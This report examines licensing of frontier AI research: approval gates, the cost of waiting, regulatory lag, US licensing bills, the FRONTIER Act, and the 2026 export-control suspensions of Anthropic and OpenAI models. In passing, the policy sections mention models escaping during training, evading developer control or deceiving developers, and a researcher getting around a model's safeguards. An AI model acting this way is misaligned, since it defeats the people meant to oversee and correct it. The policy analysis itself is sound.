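# Licensing AI research: waivers, approval gates and the effects of case-by-case permission on scientific progress

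## What a research licence is and what it costs in time

A research licensing regime is a set of rules that makes some research unlawful, unfunded or impossible until a named body permits it. Several fields already have one. In the United States, an engineer needs a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who keep certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses both examples in describing how a government might license frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

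A licence differs from most other regulation because an authority must approve the work before it starts, rather than fine a company after it breaks a rule. Every applicant therefore has to wait, including those whose work would have harmed nobody. Anderljung and colleagues thought only the riskiest AI work warranted licensing, and they worried that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

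### Terms and design choices

A licence is permission from an authority for an activity that the law forbids without it, such as driving a car. An approval gate is a point in a project that nobody may pass until a reviewer agrees. For example, a builder may have to wait for an inspector to approve the trench before pouring the foundations. A waiver is permission, given on application and usually with conditions, to do what a rule otherwise forbids. A homeowner might get a waiver to build one storey higher than the zoning code allows, provided the side windows are frosted. An exemption is a class of work that falls outside a rule without any application. The same zoning code might exempt small garden sheds. A grant condition binds people only because their funding depends on it. A student whose scholarship requires full-time study is free to go part-time, but she would lose the scholarship.

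A waiver system requires each applicant to make a case, whereas an exemption requires the people who write the rule to describe the harmless class correctly in advance, after which nobody has to file anything.

Six design choices are enough to describe any regime of this kind. The driving licence has an answer to each.

| Design choice | What it settles | The driving licence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which activity needs permission | Driving a motor vehicle on a public road |
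| Decision-maker | Who says yes or no | A government examiner |
| Deadline and default decision | How long the reviewer has, and what happens if the reviewer is late | Usually no deadline; the learner may not drive alone until she passes |
| Exemptions | What needs no application | Driving on private land, in many places |
| Conditions attached | What the holder must do in return | Wearing glasses, renewing at intervals |
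| Appeal | Who can overturn a refusal | A second test, or a court |

The default outcome when a reviewer misses the deadline may matter more than the deadline. An overloaded office lets work through if the rules allow it to start once the reviewer's time runs out, as with the thirty-day rule for new-drug trials in the United States. Where work must wait for a decision, the backlog can stop a field even if no application is refused. Some licence conditions, however, can add to knowledge, such as a requirement to publish the results whatever they are.

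### Where in a project the gate can stand

A reviewer can stop AI work at five stages. At the funding stage, a funder withholds money until a committee agrees, though anyone with other money can go ahead. At the experiment stage, the reviewer considers a single study, such as a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack. At the training stage, the reviewer can stop a developer from starting the long computation that produces a new model. At the publication stage, researchers can do the work, but the reviewer can stop them from telling anyone about it. Lawyers call a government ban of this kind prior restraint, because it stops speech before it happens. At the release stage, a company can build and study a model, but the reviewer can stop it from offering the model to the public.

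Only an early gate helps if the danger arises inside the laboratory. Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing development as well as deployment because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally well before the public sees them. The advantage of a late gate is that the reviewer can test the model itself, whereas a reviewer who must approve a training run has only plans and forecasts to judge.

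Release control, the subject of US government action in 2026, differs from research control because a company that may not release a model can still train, test and improve it. But it still affects research, because most scientists do not work at the company. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it publishes an estimate for a model once the model is public. Delaying a model's release therefore also delays the published estimate, even if METR has finished the measurement.

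An approval gate can also delay access to research tools. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic, reports a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams. The median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in preview, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. Even if the model only doubled output, a gate that kept it inside the company for six months would give the company's own researchers that advantage and withhold it from university groups trying to check the company's claims.

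### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

Under any licensing regime, reviewers will permit some harmful work and block some useful work. Stricter reviewers permit less harmful work but also block more useful work.

How strict a reviewer should be depends on the benefit *B* a project brings if it goes well, the harm *H* it does if it goes badly, and the probability *p* that it goes badly. Permission is worth giving when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the reviewer should refuse any project with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly. Extreme caution can therefore be rational where the worst case is a pandemic. But a reviewer who must answer to a committee for *H* and gets no credit for *B* behaves as though *B* were close to zero, so almost no value of *p* is low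 enough for approval.

The pressure exists because blocking useful work leaves little evidence. When permitted work does harm, the harm usually has a date and victims, and the reviewer's signature is on file. A blocked experiment has no result, so nobody can say which flaw it would have found, and the researcher has probably moved on to something that needed no permission. Counting refusals misses the people who did not apply because they expected to be refused. The best available method is to compare the field with a place or period that had no approval gate, but such comparisons are rough.

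Harm from approved research can also be hard to trace, because somebody may misuse a published method years later without anyone connecting the misuse to the approval. Still, people investigate the causes of disasters far more often than they investigate why a discovery didn't happen.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Delay is the part of a licence's burden that can be calculated. In a hypothetical example, a team runs 14-day experiments one after another, because each result determines what to try next. That length is realistic, since METR reports that one of its model evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. If it needs no approvals, the team completes 365/14, or about 26, experiments a year.

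If each experiment needs an approval that takes 30 days, the cycle becomes 44 days and the team can run about 8 experiments a year. If the team needs only one 30-day approval for the whole programme, 335 days remain for work, enough for about 24 experiments. Each approval takes the same time in both cases, but requiring one for every experiment loses the team about two thirds of its work, while requiring one for the programme loses it about a twelfth.

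If the team could apply for the next experiment on the day the current one begins, it would finish about 11 in the year, but a team that needs the current result to design the next experiment cannot apply until it has that result. Exemptions help more than applying early. If four experiments in five need no approval, the average wait falls to 6 days and the team finishes about 18 in the year.

The length of the experiment matters as much as the length of the review:

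| Length of one experiment | Per year, no approval | Per year, 30 days before each | Per year, one 30-day approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | about 180 | 11 | about 170 |
| 14 days | 26 | 8 | 24 |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Requiring approval before every experiment barely slows a developer whose training runs last half a year. It most affects short, cheap studies, which make up much of the testing for dangerous behaviour. The table also shows how approval limits the gains when AI speeds up research. A team that cuts its experiments from 14 days to 2 runs each one seven times as fast, but under per-experiment approval the number it completes in a year rises only from 8 to 11. The steps that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole process, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic describes the same effect in its own work, where human code review became a bottleneck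 once Claude, its family of AI models, was writing most of the code.

### Regulatory lag

A field keeps changing while a reviewer assesses an application. Regulatory lag is the gap between the current state of a field and the state that its rules or reviewers assume. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned that specific rules for frontier AI can quickly go out of date, and assumed that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They recommended starting with broad principles under close oversight while regulators urgently build capacity. Broad principles make it harder for applicants to know what will satisfy the reviewer, because showing that a system is "safe" is a less definite requirement than passing a listed test.

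METR's time horizon offers a way to measure the lag. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to a model's rate of success as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months, down from seven. At that rate, the time horizon grows eightfold during a one-year review. This matches Anthropic's own examples, in which a Claude model of early 2025 managed tasks of about an hour and a half and one of early 2026 managed tasks of 12 hours. A reviewer who spent that year on one application would have ruled on a kind of model that was no longer the main concern.

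The factor of eight is much less exact than it looks. A January 2026 note on the measure's limits, by one of the measure's main developers, gave a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, or about three- to fourfold growth a year (METR, 2026). In the same month, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth a year. Individual estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 12-hour figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks behind these figures.

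The measure may also have little to do with research, since its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used company data from 2026 to estimate that AI agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure himself. He put the benchmark-based estimates at more than thirty times as long. Progress also looks slower in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), where the estimated success rate of the company's agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

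METR's newer tests include work that calls for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. A model with a time horizon eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

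Even so, at the slowest of these doubling times, a year-old judgement is off by a factor of three on the measured tasks. Lag is mostly a problem with slow reviews and old rules, because even at four months per doubling the measure grows by about 19% during a 30-day review, which a competent reviewer can allow for.

Licensing might even shorten it. A reviewer who can demand evidence learns things that outsiders do not. After four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Anderljung and colleagues counted better information for regulators among the benefits of licensing development.

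### Sorting work by size and by purpose

A trigger has to be something a reviewer can check before the work begins. For training runs, the usual candidate is a compute threshold, a number of FLOP (arithmetic operations) above which a rule applies. Training the common kind of language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (word fragment) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10²⁵.

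Developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use because they have to pay for it. But compute measures the size of the run and is only a rough indicator of the model's danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed very large compute as a first way to identify models of concern, and noted that better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance. As methods improve, more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. A compute threshold does have an advantage for science, because most experiments on existing models use very little compute and fall below it without anyone having to review their purpose.

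Classifying research projects by their purpose is much harder, which complicates the seemingly obvious step of exempting safety research from a licence. Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems, and capabilities research aims to make the systems more able. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, though humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

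This is safety research, since people may one day have to supervise systems more able than themselves. It is also capabilities research, because a method that gets nearly full performance out of a strong model with only weak supervision can be used to train better models. The agents' success was a step towards automating AI research in general. Tests can serve both purposes too. In a January note, METR observes that developers can turn anything a computer can grade into a training exercise, including a test for dangerous skills.

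Companies already sort their staff by the purpose of their work. OpenAI counts the working weeks its researchers document for safety and alignment, and reports that they rose 77% between January and September 2026. Labelling work as safety research currently has few consequences. If the label carried an exemption from a 30-day wait, every team with an arguable case would claim it. A rule could instead base exemptions on features that an inspector can verify, such as whether an experiment changes the model's parameters. That would exempt most testing, but the supervision experiment would still have to wait for approval because its purpose was to train the stronger model.

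## US proposals to license frontier AI training

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) pointed out that US companies could then train AI models of any size without permission. It was one of several proposals to require developers to get a licence before training a large model, none of which Congress enacted. The bipartisan bill that reached the House in July 2026 would let developers train without a licence but give the government the power to stop them.

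### The first proposals

Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option among several. They wanted government and industry to agree on safety standards first, and developers to register and report to a regulator. The regulator could then enforce the standards by punishing violations, or by licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. A development licence would have required an exact legal description of the training runs it covered, and they admitted that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough. The definition excluded narrow models, such as a system that searches for toxic molecules, so a chemist could have trained one without a licence. They thought more targeted rules would suit such models better.

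In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline of a US AI law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Salvador cites this outline, along with statements from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as evidence that approval before release had wide support.

Salvador's own scheme copies how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above some large compute threshold would first apply for a training authorisation. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop and let the regulator verify its security. During training, the developer and the regulator would together list the requirements for release and plan experiments to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments,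 and if the model met the requirements, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer may deploy it.

Training runs below the threshold would be exempt, including most university research. A safety experiment above it would need the same authorisation as any other run. Salvador lists the threshold as one of the scheme's five main difficulties because it may fail to exclude safe large models from licensing.

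Two bills from 2024 also failed. One version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) let developers determine for themselves whether a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". Developers would not have had to wait, but the exemption relied on their honesty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the U.S. Senate, S. 5616 would have set cybersecurity standards for frontier developers. It lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

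### One application, step by step

The most detailed licensing scheme was the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), written by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. It was model legislation, a finished text that any member of Congress could introduce. *RTFB*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the act section by section, in enough detail for a reader to follow a license application from beginning to end.

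A new federal agency would sort models into tiers. At first, a model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would count as low-concern, and its developer would have no duties. In the middle tier, above that threshold, the developer would have to register a training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report the result. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall into this tier. Mowshowitz thought the compute threshold should have been higher.

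The developer of a high-concern model would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for holding the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and for deployment. A model would count as high-concern if it had a capability that could pose a major security risk or if it was at or very near the frontier. Each permit would cover only the hardware, model or group of users in the application, so a developer that decided halfway through to add a feature would have to apply again. The campaign group ControlAI proposed a similar division, with separate licences for training, compute and applications.

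For the training permit, the developer would state the maximum capabilities it intended the model to have, explain why these would be safe, and offer a theory predicting how they would develop. The developer would also need a compute budget, a schedule, a plan for halting if the predictions failed, and safeguards against the model escaping during training. Officials would score each part. The theory is the hardest part to supply. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, which is a good reason both to ask for predictions and to doubt them. Mowshowitz objected that a company could spend a fortune preparing a run and try for the highest possible score without knowing what score was enough. He wanted more of the criteria to be fixed requirements.

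Three randomly chosen officials, helped by private technical evaluators, would decide each permit application within 60 days. They could approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet this deadline. Since training without a permit would be an offence, a late decision would presumably leave the developer waiting. Even if every decision came on time, the developer would wait at least twice, once before training and once before deployment, because it could not apply to deploy a final model that did not yet exist. Two 60-day reviews would take about four months, which is how long Anthropic estimates METR's time horizon takes to double.

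A refused applicant could go to an appeal board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. Criminal courts allow appeals because convicting an innocent person is the worse error, but he considered it worse to approve a dangerous model than to refuse a safe one, and the bill gave companies several chances to get approval. He also noticed that the penalties created an odd incentive not to apply. Training after a refusal would be a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a misdemeanour.

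The bill had a fast track for specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Their developers would still have had to apply, but with a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objected to sorting systems by their use. He would have judged them by what they can do, and given an easy waiver to work that could create no new danger.

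Research projects would have paid no application fee, but the permit requirements would probably have been a bigger obstacle than a fee. For example, a university group might have wanted to test whether a high-concern model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The group would have needed a permit to hold the weights and probably another to train. Mowshowitz suggested that a narrow permit "for research" could carry looser standards.

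A group like this often depends on companies that publish their models' weights. Mowshowitz concluded that no high-concern model could qualify for publication, because anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards and nobody can shut down all the copies. The drafters told officials to weigh the benefits of open development and not to refuse applications automatically, but by his count an open model would fail five of the eight criteria for deployment. He accepted this as a consequence of taking the danger seriously. Losing access to open models might have hindered safety researchers outside the companies more than all the waiting for approval.

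The monthly test reports would go to the agency, which would give Congress statistics each year. If one company found a flaw in its model, a laboratory whose own model had the same flaw might never hear about it.

### Expertise, speed and capture

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) replaced this text with a version that bases permits on independent private audits. This moves much of the technical work out of the agency, which responds to the worry that a government office could not hire people able to judge the applications.

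The 2024 version had tried to solve the problem by letting the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay in many posts. But its senior officials could not own AI-related stocks, could not have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules guard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, but they also exclude many of the people who know how to train a large model. Mowshowitz worried both about the revolving door and that the rules were too harsh.

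Private auditors may also be hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal plan for relying on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It expects that these will take several years to develop.

Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that there would be few applications. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over a hundred million dollars, which only a handful of companies could afford. He also expected approval to narrow the gap between what companies know and what the government knows. But each application could take a lot of work. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than the 60 days the model bill allowed for a decision.

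An agency must also write rules before it can apply them. In the United States this usually means publishing a draft, considering public comments and issuing a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how US courts might treat a licensing scheme for AI. They favour such schemes, and they concluded that the constraints on agency rulemaking were the largest obstacle, because the process is too slow to keep up with AI progress. An agency could not avoid the problem by stretching its existing powers, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

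The 2024 model bill gave the agency 30 months to write the deployment requirements for its most dangerous tier. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow about 180-fold if it doubled every four months, and about 20-fold if it doubled every seven. Mark and Scher respond that Congress can delegate flexible rulemaking to an agency, and that an AI scheme would need to be more agile than earlier approval regimes were. They give no example of a regime that has been this agile. Drug regulation moved toward slower review, according to Salvador. Under the 1938 law, the Food and Drug Administration had 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster.

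Mowshowitz's main worry about regulatory capture was how permit applications would be scored. Applicants would earn points for their reputation and for a demonstrated ability to forecast what their models could do. A new company would have little evidence of either compared with one that has already trained several large models. He feared officials could lock out newcomers or refuse a permit to someone who had annoyed the government.

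The industry was close to the idea of licensing from the start. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to Anderljung and colleagues' paper. They may have been honestly worried, or their employers may have seen an advantage in rules that small competitors would struggle to meet. Either motive would explain public support for licensing, so the support is not good evidence of which one was at work.

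Mowshowitz defends discretion by arguing that the alternative also has drawbacks. If officials may not consider whether an applicant is acting in bad faith, the written rules must be strict enough to guard against the worst applicant, and everyone has to follow them.

### A power to stop

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the debate in Washington shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, because of the model's ability in cyberattacks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad bill, the Great American AI Act, for public comment (Gizmodo, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that part of the draft had become a separate bill, the *FRONTIER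 Act* (2026), which imposes duties that grow with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report by the time of each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
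| Very large | The same with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Before training a model, a large developer would have to pay a fee and file a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The statement would not need an official's approval. The bill would license only the verifiers, who judge whether a company is controlling its risks well enough. They would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This standard is close to the inequality between *B* and *H* given earlier.

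It is unclear how strict the verifiers would be. They would have reason to be cautious, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fail the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the companies would choose which verifier to hire, both of which could encourage leniency.

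The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a weapon or evaded its developer's control. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait.

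The provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company could request a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until one was issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the provisional order. A draft bill from Anthropic, with the same thresholds of harm, would require a court order.

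The default is therefore the reverse of that in a licensing scheme. If officials do nothing, the developer carries on working, and any order already in force expires. The 2024 model bill also included emergency powers, but they were much broader. It would have let the President suspend permits, seize weights or halt AI work generally for up to a year without asking Congress.

A power to stop works only if somebody notices the danger in time. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but only the very large developers would have a verifier. Mark and Scher argue for approval in advance because, they say, governments usually act after a disaster. The United States, for instance, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that people could recover in the same way from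 losing control of a system more intelligent than themselves. If they are right, waiting for approval may be worthwhile, though officials would still have to base their licensing decisions on forecasts alone.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrict research less than the licensing schemes would. A university that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report when it released the model, but would not need an auditor if it spent less than $1 billion on AI. A company could give outsiders a model mainly for evaluation without having to publish this report. A model deceiving its developer can count as a reportable incident, but the definition excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so safety researchers could keep running these tests without filing a report each time.

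An emergency order could still interrupt their work. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind anyone who knew of the order and was working with the company on the suspended activity. An order could apply to particular people or purposes, so the Secretary could exempt safety testing but would not have to.

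Unlike the 2024 model bill, this bill would require developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a model, and large developers to publish their audit reports. They could redact trade secrets and security details if they gave a justification. For models used only internally, developers would send regular risk summaries to the government in confidence.

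### The rules it would replace

Several states have already opted for disclosure requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites measures in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) as examples. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

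Disclosure laws like these let a company train a model first and explain itself in writing afterwards. According to the findings in S. 8828, a bill before the New York State Senate, disclosure should be compulsory because the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as the federal bill.

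The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws. The wording on audits also includes approval as a condition of training, so it would probably prevent a state from creating its own licence. States could still protect children, set rules for their own use of AI and apply general laws.

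Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so much state law. The Institute for Security and Technology also warned that a ban on state rules can take effect long before the federal methods and assessors exist. The deadlines in the FRONTIER Act suggest how long that gap could be. Officials would have to write the rules for verifiers within 180 days of enactment, and the very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire one. Even if the first licence came as soon as the rules were due, a company could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire a verifier.

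The bill would also limit the executive branch's control of model releases. Its emergency orders would become the only way for anyone in the government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

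## US government control of model releases in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the executive branch was controlling some model releases without any licensing law. It used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. Officials also wrote a framework for reviewing new models. They called it voluntary and did not publish it.

### From June to December

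The government worried most about cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic gave its new Mythos model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

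The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review process. They were to develop a classified test of how well models carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The section says that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

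The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US and including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordering this gave no details of the danger. The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5, launched that week, was the public version, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to far fewer users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company switched off both products for everyone because it could not check users'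 nationality in real time.

An Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

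OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes both Altman and Axios.

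Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and kept it confidential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios reporting relayed by tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The White House then previewed the framework to selected companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. By then OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, which Altman called "productive".

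On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about their internal controls. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, cites a White House statement that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a timetable by the end of December for technical controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. None of these commitments requires the companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

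### How export law reached a model

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technical information abroad is an export, and so is revealing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call the latter a "deemed export", because the law treats the information as if it had gone to that person's home country. For example, a company that needs a licence to send a chip design to India also needs one to show the design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose.

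Commerce usually publishes a list of the items it controls. It can also notify a single company by letter that particular exports need a licence, and the Anthropic directive was one of these "is-informed" letters. It took effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment, and so avoided the slow rulemaking that Mark and Scher had identified as the biggest obstacle to licensing AI.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

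The lawyers found it hard to apply either ground to the case. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify which item Anthropic's models were necessary for. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for foreigners from every country. The lawyers did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

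They also doubted whether remote use counted as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model stays in a data centre. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that its drafters thought existing law did not cover it. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export would be the model's weights, the act of answering or the capability itself. The answer would determine how many other online services need a licence.

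A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, a court may never decide whether the letter was lawful. Hoefer is more worried that individual actions like this one can accumulate into rules that nobody proposed or debated.

Two exclusions, neither of which requires an application, keep most academic work outside the export regulations. The first covers published information, such as a paper or a program that anyone may obtain and pass on. The second covers fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend and are free to publish. A university can therefore discuss unpublished results from such research with a foreign doctoral student without asking the Commerce Department.

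The fundamental-research exclusion covers what researchers produce, but not controlled technology they are given to work with. In June a university team could have published its findings about Fable 5, but the exclusion would not have entitled a Canadian member to keep using the model. The exclusion also does little for safety researchers whose company keeps their results secret, because those results are not intended for publication.

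### The rule on model weights

Commerce had earlier tried to control models with a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created a control, numbered 4E091, on exporting the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It did not limit training or settle whether remote use of a model counted as an export. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule in detail.

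Companies based in the United States and 18 allied places could export controlled model weights to most of the world without applying for a license if they stored the weights securely. For other exports of these weights outside the allied group, the Commerce Department would presume that license applications should be denied.

The rule excluded published weights, so a developer could still release its model to everyone. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exclusion was a clever way to limit regulatory lag, because more closed models would become exempt as open models improved, without an amendment to the rule. Officials would still have had to judge which model was more powerful.

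The control on model weights, 4E091, never became a working licence system. Companies did not have to comply until May 2025, and the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Commerce formally rescinded the rule, including 4E091, through a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

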